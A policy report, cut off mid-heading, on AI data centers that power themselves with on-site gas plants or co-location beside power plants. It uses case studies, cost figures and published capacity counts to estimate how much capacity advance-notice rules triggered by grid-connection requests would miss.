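# AI data centers that generate their own power, and how to write notice rules that still catch them

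## How a data center gets power, and what a grid-connection trigger detects

A data center is a building or cluster of buildings that houses computers and the equipment to power and cool them. AI data centers hold mostly specialized chips for training and running AI models, and they use electricity on the scale of heavy industry. Developers now plan single campuses that would draw at least a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

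A government that wants to know about such a site before it opens can write an advance-notice rule, which requires someone to tell an authority about a planned data center. The rule needs a trigger, the event or size that creates this duty. One obvious trigger is a grid-connection request, which the industry calls an "interconnection request". This is a formal application to a utility or grid operator to connect a new load (anything that consumes power) or a new power plant, and a developer must file one to get power from the grid.

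But some developers now generate their own power on site with gas turbines, engines or fuel cells, or build beside an existing power plant. They may request a grid connection late, never request one, or understate the site's size in the request. How much information an authority loses depends on what the request would have revealed, so this section first describes the ordinary case, in which a data center gets its power from the grid.

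### From a land purchase to first power

In an ordinary project, the developer first buys a site or an option on one, preferably near a high-voltage line with spare capacity. Property records then show the location and the buyer, but the buyer is often a shell company with an uninformative name, and deeds don't include the planned power demand.

A request for grid service gives the place where the load will connect, its peak draw and the date the customer wants service, but it may not name the AI company. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the process at PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Either a utility or other "Eligible Customer" applies for transmission service on the load's behalf, or a utility that already takes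 service notifies PJM of the new load. Both routes can put the utility's name on PJM's paperwork instead of the AI company's. For a new delivery point, the utility must give "as much advance notice as reasonably practicable", but this standard doesn't set a number of months.

Engineers then model whether the existing lines and substations can carry the new demand and what upgrades it needs. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, puts a big new load through up to three studies beyond the usual ones. It charges a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 deposit for the main study. By the end of this stage, the operator knows how the load will behave and roughly when power can arrive. The megawatt figure can still mislead, because many data centers draw far less power when they open than once they fill up, as PJM's transmission owners told FERC.

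The customer then signs an agreement, commits to pay its share of the upgrades and usually accepts a schedule that raises its megawatts in steps. The agreement is a much firmer signal to an authority than the request. (A signal is any record or physical trace that reveals a site, whether or not anyone had a duty to report it.) Crews build the substation and the line to it, both visible from the road, and then the utility energizes the site. By then the lead time, the gap between a signal appearing and the first AI chips running on the site's power, may be only weeks.

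The grid-connection request comes at the start of this sequence, and long waits made it look like a good early warning. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves northern Virginia's data center cluster, put the wait for its largest new data centers at up to seven years. SPP has created an interim service for large loads waiting for firm capacity, and it can also last seven years. A developer facing such a wait has to file long before ordering chips, perhaps before knowing which chips to order.

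Long queues also include many projects that nobody will build. IFP (2026), a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts Dominion's queue at about 70 gigawatts, while the utility's all-time peak demand is 24 gigawatts. American Electric Power, another large utility, has about 190 gigawatts waiting. Much of this must be speculation, or the same project applying in several places. FERC wants to deter both, and has suggested that applicants disclose any substantially similar request they have pending for the same customer. An authority that received a copy of every request today would learn of nearly every grid-connected site years ahead, but it would have to pick those sites out from many projects that will never be built.

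A longer queue gives earlier warning, but it also gives the developer a stronger reason to leave the queue and buy turbines, and this second effect matters more for notice rules. IFP counts "behind-the-meter workarounds", meaning generation on the customer's side of the utility meter, among the visible costs of delay.

### Megawatts and chips

These rules set thresholds in megawatts, which can be counted in at least three ways. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Total site power adds cooling and electrical losses. Nameplate capacity is a generator's maximum output as rated by its manufacturer. A self-powered site usually installs more nameplate capacity than it needs so that it can keep running while some generators are down.

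Take a site with 100 megawatts of IT power. Assume, for round numbers, that cooling and losses add a quarter, that each generator produces 25 megawatts, that the operator wants two spares, and that each AI chip accounts for 2 kilowatts once its share of processors, memory and networking is included. Then:

- Total site power is 100 × 1.25 = 125 megawatts.
- Five generators carry that load. With two spares the site has seven, for a nameplate capacity of 175 megawatts.
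- The number of chips is 100,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 50,000.

The number of chips is the least certain figure. The same building holds about 67,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each and about 33,000 at 3 kilowatts, so a fixed megawatt threshold will correspond to different numbers of chips as hardware changes. The generator calculation matters more to someone drafting a rule, because the same site can count as 100, 125 or 175 megawatts depending on what is measured. A rule with a 150-megawatt threshold would cover the site only if it used the measure that gives 175.

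Grid regulators have already had to decide what a megawatt limit should measure. When PJM proposed applying a 50-megawatt limit on certain on-site power to the generators' combined nameplate capacity, FERC told it to count load instead, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, proposed two tests. It would treat any load above 50 megawatts as large, and call it a "computational load" if at least 25 megawatts of that comes from IT equipment, Howland (2026) reported in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*. The second test would let MISO distinguish data centers from steel mills, which it could not do using total megawatts alone.

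### The duties that hang on a connection

Texas has the clearest duty in force. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers who ask for a new or larger connection at transmission voltage within ERCOT, the grid that serves most of the state. The threshold is 75 megawatts of total load at a single site, and the state's utility commission can lower it. Customers above the threshold must pay for a study, show that they control the land, disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas, and give information about their backup generators. They must also accept what Compute Law Blog calls "mandatory curtailment during grid emergencies". A Texas official could learn a project's location, size and date from this process, and get some idea whether the project is real. These requirements apply only when a customer asks for a connection, so they don't cover a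 developer who never asks for one.

The federal effort has changed considerably since October 2025, when the energy secretary directed FERC to consider standard national procedures for connecting large loads. The Department of Energy's *Ensuring the Timely and Orderly Interconnection of Large Loads* (2025) sets the threshold at "greater than 20 MW", the same threshold FERC uses for large generators. If FERC had adopted it, the procedures would have covered sites with about 8,000 chips.

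FERC instead issued six "show cause" orders on June 18, 2026, one to each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, telling them to justify their existing rules for large loads or propose better ones. National Law Review attributes the choice to speed, lower litigation risk and room for regional differences, after states had objected to the reach of the original proposal. In the order to PJM, FERC suggested that a large load might reasonably be a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak of 50 megawatts or more, connecting above 69 kilovolts. The suggested definition covers only a load that "is not part of a co-location arrangement", so it excludes a data center on a power plant's side of the connection point. FERC deals with those sites at PJM in a separate proceeding.

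None of this binds a data center yet. The June orders changed no tariff and prescribed no rules that grid operators had to adopt, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out. The operators filed their proposals on November 16 (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, describes five of them as proposing sweeping tariff reforms, which FERC now has to judge. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, has left open the possibility of a national rule later.

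Two features of the federal effort limit its use as a source of notice even if FERC approves everything. First, FERC's authority covers the study of transmission service, while the states control retail sales, siting and construction, so no federal official ever approves the data center itself. Second, the effort is meant to speed up the process. PJM proposes to study load and generation requests together in a single one-year review. If that works, an authority relying on the request will have much less warning than it might have expected from the seven-year queue.

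The third duty comes closest to a national register of large data centers. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards that owners and operators of the high-voltage grid must follow, subject to FERC's approval. It has not normally registered electricity customers. Data centers changed that because they can stop drawing power from the grid instantly. On July 22, 2026, data center demand fell by about 3.8 gigawatts after a routine fault on Dominion's system. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation from ERCOT, describes that event and the draft rules.

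NERC's initial threshold in April 2026 was 20 megawatts, connected at 60 kilovolts, with more than 1 megawatt of IT load, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The version that NERC (2026) put out for comment in August replaced the single category with two, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. According to Meier, the new threshold is 50 megawatts at 100 kilovolts or more. A site qualifies if it primarily contains IT infrastructure for purposes that include AI, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software services, and if it "is supplied through electrical equipment that is connected to the BPS" (the bulk power system, or interconnected high-voltage grid).

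That last condition excludes an off-grid site, one with no working connection to the public grid, whatever its size. The rule might or might not cover a campus that runs 300 megawatts on its own turbines and keeps a 20-megawatt line to the utility, because the slide is unclear about whether the 50 megawatts refer to the site or the connection. A lawyer for the campus would surely argue that they refer to the connection.

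For the sites it covers, registration would produce unusually good information for an authority interested in AI. The draft standards require grid planners to collect the amount or percentage of IT infrastructure at each site and its expected uses, with updates at least every 13 months. But the data would go to grid planners rather than to that authority, and the registered owner is whoever "owns and maintains" the site, which may be a landlord who rents the halls to an AI company.

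In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file its standards and registration rules by the end of the year (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks*, 2026). The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026), and NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). The remaining step is FERC's approval. Meier advises companies to prepare for implementation from 2027, while IFP, writing before the ballot, doubted that enforceable duties would arrive before 2028.

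The table sets the thresholds side by side and converts them to chips with the assumptions used above.

| Duty | Size | Voltage | Rough number of chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW at one site | Transmission | 30,000 | In force |
| Energy Department proposal | More than 20 MW | No separate floor in the definition | 8,000 | Not adopted |
| FERC's suggested definition | 50 MW peak | Above 69 kV | 20,000 | Operators' proposals before FERC |
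| NERC registration | 50 MW | 100 kV or more | 20,000 | Awaiting FERC approval |

### Trading speed for security

All of these grid rules are meant to address blackouts and who pays for new lines. IFP's paper proposes using grid rules to impose AI-security duties as well. The energy secretary's proposal included a faster connection process for curtailable loads, meaning customers who agree to use less grid power when supply is short. IFP would open that process only to data centers that accept a set of security controls. They would have to separate their AI computing from the systems that control power, restrict remote access by vendors, guard their substations and relay panels, and promptly tell the grid operator about any cyber incident that could affect their load. An outside party would attest to their compliance before the site received power and periodically afterwards.

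IFP argues that the threat is moving faster than the standards. It points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws in a few weeks of testing, and reasons that an attacker with similar tools could take over a data center's load-management software and swing its demand by gigawatts. Since NERC's first round of standards leaves out cyber and physical security, a condition in the connection agreement would cover the gap at least a year sooner. But the controls are meant to protect the grid from the data center. Some of them, such as the network separation, would probably also make it harder to steal a model, but none of them address who trains which models.

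The proposal would not directly cover a site that never connects to the grid. IFP says that even among ordinary applicants, only loads that want the fast lane would have to meet the conditions, and the rest would stay under the general tariff and whatever NERC eventually requires. A developer that relies on its own turbines need not apply at all. At best, the proposal would reach such developers indirectly. Private power is expensive because the developer has to build extra generation for backup and run its own small grid, so a quick connection might tempt some developers back to the grid. That seems plausible for a company still choosing, but much less so for one that has already paid for its turbines. A site that uses on-site generation as bridge power until its grid connection arrives could train models for that whole period before any condition applied. FERC has not taken up the idea,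 and the five categories of reform that the National Law Review lists from the June orders include no security conditions.

### Notice of AI data centers as such

No law or international agreement in force seems to require advance notice of AI data centers specifically. But legislatures in many places have taken up data center bills, so a drafter should check the relevant jurisdiction before relying on this. The closest existing rules apply whether or not a facility is used for AI. Texas officials learn of a large load whether it is a chip cluster or a smelter. European Union rules require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report energy figures every year, but only once the site is running.

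The United States came close to requiring reports based on computing capacity. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, including its location and total computing power. The interim threshold was 10^20 operations per second in one data center, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of the leading chips of the time. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports that would also have covered clusters a company planned to acquire or develop within six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The threshold didn't depend on the source of the electricity, so a data center running entirely on its own turbines would have had to report like any other.

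## Which self-powered sites the trigger misses, and how many

A rule that depends on grid-connection requests can fail in three ways. If the developer never files a request, the authority doesn't know the site exists. If the developer files only once the site is running, the authority gets no advance notice. And if the request covers only some of the power the site will use, the authority will think the site is smaller than it is.

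A campus can fit more than one of these categories, because companies add buildings over several years and power each batch differently. One campus can have an old grid connection, a new private power plant and a pending request for more grid power. So the useful questions about each site below are whether anyone had a grid request on file, for how many megawatts, and when.

### Socrates: no request for the new buildings

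To power the latest expansion of its data center campus in New Albany, Ohio, Meta turned to Williams, a gas pipeline company, which agreed to build and run two gas-fired power plants for Meta's use alone. The plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, are each formally rated at 200 megawatts. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports in its profile *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* that each plant has 30 turbines and engines that could together produce up to 258 megawatts.

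Neither plant connects to the public grid. *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025), an announcement by the state regulator, the Ohio Power Siting Board, states this explicitly for the northern plant. The American Public Power Association reported that in June 2026 the board approved a third plant for Meta, a 250-megawatt plant in New Albany that also has no grid connection.

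No grid request is known for the buildings these plants supply. Other buildings on the campus have grid service, so the utility has known about Meta in New Albany for years. An authority that relied on grid requests would list the campus at its old size and miss an addition of 400 megawatts. Under the previous section's assumptions (a quarter extra for cooling and losses, 2 kilowatts per chip), that is enough for about 160,000 chips.

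In *Bypassing the Grid*, Cleanview's 2026 survey of self-powered data centers, Thomas attributes the trend in New Albany partly to the local utility. AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center agreements in March 2023 and lifted the moratorium only in July 2025, so a request filed while Meta was planning Socrates would have made no progress for some time. The utility's new tariff makes data centers pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for 12 years. This is a sensible way to clear speculative projects out of a queue, but it also gives a developer with its own power plant a strong reason not to file a request just in case.

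The project did leave a public record elsewhere. Williams' subsidiary first filed with the siting board in March 2025, and Socrates South began operating 17 months later, in August 2026. Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026), in *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity*, attribute about three of those months to permitting and 14 to construction. They write for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors off-grid supply. But the application was for a power plant, the applicant was called Will-Power OH, and the customer was called Sidecat, so a reader had to know that Sidecat belongs to Meta to connect the project to AI.

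Meta may still ask for a grid connection. Cleanview expects Meta to connect the gas-fed buildings after its 10-year contract with Williams expires, which would put the request around 2036.

### El Paso: a late request and a partial one

Meta bought 1,039 acres from the city of El Paso, Texas, in December 2023, broke ground in October 2025 and wants the campus to reach 1 gigawatt by 2028. Part of its power would come from McCloud, a 366-megawatt plant of 813 small gas generators next to the site. The local utility, El Paso Electric, would own the plant, and Enchanted Rock would build and run it.

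McCloud would start off-grid. Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026) describes a five-year "bridge period" from 2027, in which the plant would supply only the data center and stay separate from the utility's transmission lines. The utility could then connect the plant to its system, and it plans to spread the cost over all its customers if the state agrees. McCloud might therefore not be connected until 2032.

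But Meta did ask the utility for grid power at the same campus. According to Cleanview's *Meta El Paso (McCloud)*, the first 220 megawatts will come from El Paso Electric's existing plants. That arrangement was in place by December 2025 at the latest, when the utility applied to the state for permission to build McCloud. An authority with a threshold of 50 or 75 megawatts would therefore have learned of the campus. It would have put the size at 220 megawatts, when the first phases add up to 586 and the target is 1,000. (The Texas duty on large loads wouldn't have helped, because El Paso lies outside ERCOT.)

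The full cost of the McCloud plant became public only because a regulated utility needed a state certificate for it and the city government objected. The City of El Paso's *City Opposes Proposed McCloud Generation CCN* (2026) puts the cost at $551.8 million, up from a first estimate of $473 million, and the city has asked the state to refuse the certificate. A private power company building the same generators for Meta might not have faced this process.

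Vantage Data Centers' site in Sterling, Virginia, is a simpler case of bridge power. It has run entirely on its own eight turbines, with a total capacity of 132 megawatts, since September 2025, and Vantage intends to connect it to the grid later. Vantage built the plant because the utility had told it that a connection would take many years, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Vantage had evidently approached the utility before it bought turbines, but this doesn't prove that a request was on file, because utilities also give that kind of answer to informal inquiries. If one was, an authority with a copy would have known about the site but expected the load to appear in the 2030s, and might not have looked at the site until then.

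This is probably the more common form of lateness. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes bridge power as the most popular approach to on-site generation, and xAI's first Memphis site also started on turbines and connected to the grid later. A developer that plans to use the grid eventually has good reason to join the queue early, so its request may come well before its connection.

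### Abilene: a full-size request with the wrong schedule

Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is the campus that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI and Oracle. People often cite it as a self-powered data center because it has 360 megawatts of gas turbines, but its plans include a grid connection large enough for the whole campus. insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center* (2024) reported in July 2024 that the first phase would be 200 megawatts and that the site could grow to 1.2 gigawatts. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) described a 1.2-gigawatt grid interconnection for the site, with gas turbines for backup.

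So someone had filed a request by March 2025, and probably before the July 2024 announcement, which already gave the 1.2-gigawatt figure. A grid trigger would have caught Abilene at full size at least six months before its first 200 megawatts started running in September 2025, and likely more than a year before. The request was probably in the name of Lancium, the company that prepared the land and arranged the power, rather than Crusoe, Oracle or OpenAI.

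A grid request wouldn't show how quickly the site can grow here. A customer with turbines can increase its power use faster than the stepped schedule in its grid agreement. Suppose the grid could deliver only 200 megawatts to Abilene in early 2026. An authority reading the grid schedule would expect a 200-megawatt site, but with its turbines the campus could have drawn up to 560 megawatts. The gap may widen. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that Crusoe has ordered 29 large turbines, nearly 1 gigawatt, without naming a location for them, and that together with the other turbines on order they would match the campus's planned 1.2 gigawatts almost exactly.

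Crusoe filed the air-permit application for the turbines in January 2025, a year before they were completed. An authority would have learned about the extra capacity from the application, but only after the first public news of the campus.

At other sites, the grid request understates the load more plainly. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a data center that needs 1,000 megawatts, builds 1,200 megawatts of its own generation and asks the grid for 250. They note that ERCOT has a framework for this, which lets on-site generation reduce the transmission capacity a large load needs. The developer has hidden nothing and has asked for exactly as much grid power as it wants, but its request is only a quarter of the site's load.

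Meta's data center near Bowling Green, Ohio, will have both a connection to the local grid and 350 megawatts of off-grid gas generation, according to Cleanview's *Meta Bowling Green (Apollo)*. The Goodnight campus in Texas, which Crusoe is developing with Google, would combine grid power, wind and batteries with 933 megawatts of gas turbines. Holbrook and colleagues call the turbines "off-grid", while Cleanview describes the campus as a mix of grid and private power. Someone writing a rule for "off-grid data centers" would have to decide whether the term refers to the turbines or the campus.

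### Why developers pay more for their own power

The El Paso filings show roughly how much more private power costs. El Paso Electric told the state that electricity from McCloud would cost an average of $41.70 per megawatt-hour. The utility's other gas plants produce it for $22.54 to $26.75, which is $15 to $19 less. A megawatt of demand that runs all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, so the premium is $131,000 to $168,000 per megawatt each year.

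The revenue at stake is far larger. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year. One basis for this is a contract from September 2025, in which Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts:

$17.4 billion ÷ 5 years ÷ 300 megawatts = $11.6 million per megawatt-year.

A developer that waits one more year for the grid therefore gives up as much revenue as it would pay for 70 to 90 years of the higher power bill. This somewhat overstates the cost of waiting, since revenue isn't profit and waiting also delays some costs. But it may not delay the biggest cost, the chips, which lose value quickly while idle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in.

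Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for an islanded data center at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. They say that a company selling access to leading AI models can earn $100 billion a year from the same gigawatt, at margins above 90%, so the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. Their revenue figure is nearly ten times Thomas's because his is what the owner of the chips earns by renting them out, while theirs is what an AI company earns by selling the output. On the rental figure, the plant costs about five months of revenue, which is still a bargain if the alternative is a seven-year queue.

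A site with 100 megawatts of IT power loses about $97 million in revenue for every month of delay. If a notice duty attached to the grid process adds even a few weeks, some developers will have a reason to avoid both the grid and the duty. Thomas suspects something similar has already happened in Texas, where the curtailment rules in Senate Bill 6 may have sped up the move to private power.

Developers also accept that private power is less reliable, which is easier to do when a site is used for training. A training run regularly saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint, so if the power fails, the company loses only the work since the last one. At a data center that serves users, an outage cuts off paying customers. Holbrook and colleagues have seen islanded projects that plan to be available 99% or 99.9% of the time, and to reach 99.9% or 99.99%, respectively, once they connect to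 the grid. A site is down for about three and a half days a year at 99%, nine hours at 99.9%, and less than one hour at 99.99%.

Thomas thinks this is one reason so many of the largest self-powered projects serve companies like OpenAI that need capacity for training. But the 20-day payback assumes income from users, so a company that believes that figure would also want to run user-facing services on private power. Still, training sites are the ones an authority concerned with powerful new models would most want to know about, and they lose the least by going without the grid.

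### What the counts include

Published counts of self-powered data centers range from 12 to 130 projects, and from about 11 to 189 gigawatts, mostly because firms count different things.

Thomas's survey, from mid-2026, gives the clearest breakdown by stage. He found 59 US data centers with about 90 gigawatts of planned on-site generation:

| Stage | Sites | Gigawatts | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
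| Announced | 33 | 53.3 | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| Running | 4 | 2.0 | 2.2% |

The low figure for construction could mislead, because Thomas assigns the stage according to the power plant. A campus with five buildings going up but no generators on site yet doesn't count as under construction in this table. It does count in his forecast for 2027, which has 7.8 gigawatts in projects under construction. For a notice rule, the building work matters at least as much as the power plant, since the chips will go into the buildings.

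*Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that by October, running capacity had nearly doubled since the June survey and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026), which summarizes that magazine's November article, reports more than 100 US plants with over 115 gigawatts as of October. It also gives Cleanview's latest figures of 4.9 gigawatts running and 15.8 under construction. Four times the June figure of 1.1 gigawatts under construction would be less than 5, so much of the jump to 15.8 presumably comes from a change in method. Cleanview now records the status of each generating unit and had said it was rethinking how it tracks these plants.

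BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counts only gas-fired projects, worldwide. In March 2026 it had 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the United States, with about 114 gigawatts planned, 2 gigawatts running and around 7.5 gigawatts under construction, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By November its total had reached 181 gigawatts, 165 of them in the United States. BloombergNEF treats that figure as an indication of scale, not a forecast, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). The count includes data centers that do no AI work.

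The largest total is 189 gigawatts of US gas plants meant to power data centers directly, with 16.9 gigawatts under construction. It comes from *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, Martos's August 2026 analysis for Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that keeps a worldwide list of power plants.

S&P Global's research arm, CERA, measures data center capacity instead. Through the first quarter of 2026, it tracked 130 North American projects with plans for on-site generation, and those sites have 186 gigawatts of data center capacity, according to DiChristopher and Staines (2026). A campus that expects half of its power from the grid still counts in full, so the total doesn't show how much power the sites would generate themselves.

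Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risk, has the narrowest count. It includes only sites where on-site power is the main supply, which leaves 12 projects with 10.6 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*. Most of the sites in the other counts are therefore probably planning to combine on-site and grid power, or to switch to the grid later.

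Holbrook and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis count equipment that developers have committed to buy, not announcements. They find 75 gigawatts of binding orders for AI data centers, about 20 of them from the second quarter of 2026. They expect about 3 gigawatts of IT power to run on private plants by the end of the year. That is consistent with Cleanview's figure of 4.9 gigawatts of generators already running, which would support 2.8 gigawatts of IT power at the previous section's ratio of 175 megawatts of generators to 100 of IT power.

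| Count | What it includes | Planned or ordered | Under construction | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, June 2026 | US sites, all on-site generation | 90 GW | 1.1 GW | 2 GW |
| Newsroom America, October–November 2026 | US gas plants | Over 115 GW | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |
| Bloomberg, March 2026 | Gas plants worldwide | 114 GW | 7.5 GW | 2 GW |
| EconoTimes, November 2026 | Gas plants worldwide | 181 GW | – | – |
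| Martos, August 2026 | US gas plants | 189 GW | 16.9 GW | – |
| DiChristopher and Staines, early 2026 | Total size of North American sites with on-site plans | 186 GW | – | – |
| Axios, 2026 | Sites with mainly on-site power | 10.6 GW | – | – |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | Binding equipment orders | 75 GW | – | About 3 GW of IT power by year-end |

### How many of the plans will happen

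Forecasters expect far less on-site generation than the announcements suggest. CERA expects on-site plants to serve 22 to 32 gigawatts of North American data center demand through 2030, or 26% of new capacity. Enverus, an energy data company, expects 22.5 gigawatts in the United States from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of additions (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*).

Enverus and CERA forecast similar amounts of self-powered capacity. Their percentages differ mostly because they disagree about how much the whole industry will build. If 22.5 gigawatts is 36% of the total, Enverus expects about 62 gigawatts of new data centers. If the middle of CERA's range is 26% of its total, CERA expects about 104 gigawatts.

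Several prominent projects have run into trouble. New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline that would have supplied gas to Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI with 2.45 gigawatts of planned fuel cells. Thomas concluded from satellite images that the campus will probably miss its 2027 opening. Seven of the nine deliveries in Nebius's Microsoft contract depended on a gas plant in New Jersey. Nebius struggled to get an air permit for the plant and has since switched to fuel cells. Fermi America's website described its giant campus near Amarillo, Texas, as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months. The company had no tenant, so it couldn't raise the money to build.

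The sites that have opened have had problems too. According to Axios, Abilene reportedly went offline for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. At a smaller off-grid data center in Virginia, the turbines failed for 24 hours and the site ran on diesel generators while wildfire smoke was already polluting the air. Jigar Shah, an energy investor, told Axios that this is "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and that much of the predicted capacity won't appear. Christian Okoye, who runs Occam Edge, compares the plans to the fiber-optic cable left unused after the dotcom bust.

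These are good reasons to discount the announced totals, but they don't show that the trend is fading. Socrates South opened on time. In June, Thomas estimated a total of 5 gigawatts by the end of 2027 in a pessimistic case, and 13 if every project with a signed tenant kept to its schedule. Cleanview's count of running capacity had nearly reached the pessimistic figure by November 2026, more than a year early, though the change of method may account for some of that. The counts may also miss sites. In October, Thomas reported that a gas plant in West Jordan, Utah, one of the largest serving a US data center, had recently started with almost no media attention.

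When an off-grid plan fails, some developers will give up and sell their turbines, and Holbrook and colleagues see a secondary market in turbines emerging. Others will turn to the grid and file a request, which would bring them within a grid trigger, though perhaps after the buildings are up.

### The share a grid trigger would miss

The forecasts for the self-powered share of new capacity range from 26% to 36%. A grid trigger would miss less than that, because much of this capacity will be at campuses whose developers also request grid power. They want it because it is cheaper in the long run, makes the site more reliable, and frees the on-site generators to replace the diesel backup units that a data center would otherwise buy. Thomas calls "behind the meter now, grid later" the most striking pattern in his survey.

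Nobody seems to have published a figure for the capacity at sites with no grid request, so a rough estimate is the best available. The narrowest count, Occam Edge's 10.6 gigawatts of mainly self-powered sites, gives a lower bound of about 12% of Thomas's 90 gigawatts.

For an upper bound, ten of the campuses that Thomas profiles have clear enough plans to sort. Four appear to have no grid plans for the load in question:

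- Socrates in Ohio, with 0.4 gigawatts.
- The Monarch campus in West Virginia, with 2 gigawatts in its first phase.
- Joule's campus in Utah, which has ordered 4 gigawatts of engines.
- Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, Texas, with 2.6 gigawatts.

Six sites have a grid connection or seem to be seeking one: Abilene, El Paso, Bowling Green, Goodnight, Vantage's Virginia site and Project Jade in Wyoming. Jade is the least certain, because Cleanview's *Project Jade* infers its grid plans from substations in the site drawings. The four sites without grid plans have about 9 gigawatts of generation, roughly 60% of the total, and these six have about 5.7. That percentage probably overstates the share the trigger misses. Joule's campus accounts for almost half of the 9 gigawatts and had no tenant in mid-2026. Developers of some of the four may also have filed a grid connection request before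 giving up on the grid, which would have alerted an authority.

Multiplying the bounds gives the range:

- Low: 12% of 26% is about 3% of new capacity.
- High: 60% of 36% is about 22%.

Using CERA's range of 22 to 32 GW, this is between about 3 and 19 GW by 2030. About 10% of new capacity seems a reasonable single guess, but the inputs are too weak to favor it over 5% or 15%. Even the low end would power around a million chips.

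Those figures cover only sites that the authority would never learn about through grid requests. The rest of the self-powered capacity would be at campuses with a request on file, which might include the full load, as at Abilene, or only a fraction of it, as at El Paso. If every such request left out the on-site part, the trigger would get the size or the date wrong for all of the self-powered capacity, 26% to 36% of the total. A high threshold makes this worse, because the trigger misses any campus that requests less grid power than the threshold, however much the campus generates.

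For now, the trigger misses much less capacity outside the United States, which has all but 16 of BloombergNEF's 181 gigawatts. An international agreement that relied on grid requests would miss sites mostly in one member country, which could make it awkward to negotiate.

A percentage of total capacity also understates the problem for a rule aimed at the most powerful AI systems, because some of the biggest sites have no plans to connect to the grid. Holbrook and colleagues reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would soon start operations at its off-grid campus in Shackelford County, which will run on more than 500 gas engines. They put its IT power at 1.4 gigawatts, or about 700,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each.

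## Data centers beside power plants

A data center can connect to a power plant instead of a utility's line, an arrangement the industry calls co-location. It can then be physically tied to the grid without ever appearing in a load request. The only grid filing may be the plant's own, which may be decades older than the data center.

### Which side of the connection point

A grid-connected plant joins the transmission system at its "point of interconnection", with the plant's own equipment on one side and the public grid on the other. A co-located data center connects on the plant's side, rather than on the grid's side as an ordinary data center does, so the power it buys from the plant never has to cross the point.

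Suppose a 1,000-megawatt plant starts to supply a 400-megawatt data center this way. The most the grid can receive from the plant falls from 1,000 megawatts to 600. An authority that reads only load requests would see no new customer. Unless the owner had amended the plant's connection agreement, it would list the 1,000-megawatt generator but not the data center.

The plant and the data center are still connected to the grid and run in step with it, so the grid absorbs small mismatches between the plant's output and the data center's use. If the plant suddenly shut down, the data center would draw its 400 megawatts from the grid, so designers may add relays to disconnect the data center. PJM has seen such relays fail, and the loads then took grid power, according to FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025).

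Until that order, PJM's transmission owners argued that such a load had to apply for grid service, while some plant owners argued that a load that never draws grid power did not. FERC found that transmission owners had treated similar proposals differently, so what an authority could learn from load requests depended partly on whose territory the site was in. By November 2024, studies had been requested in PJM for nearly 8.5 gigawatts of proposed co-located load, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*.

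### Amazon at the Susquehanna nuclear plant

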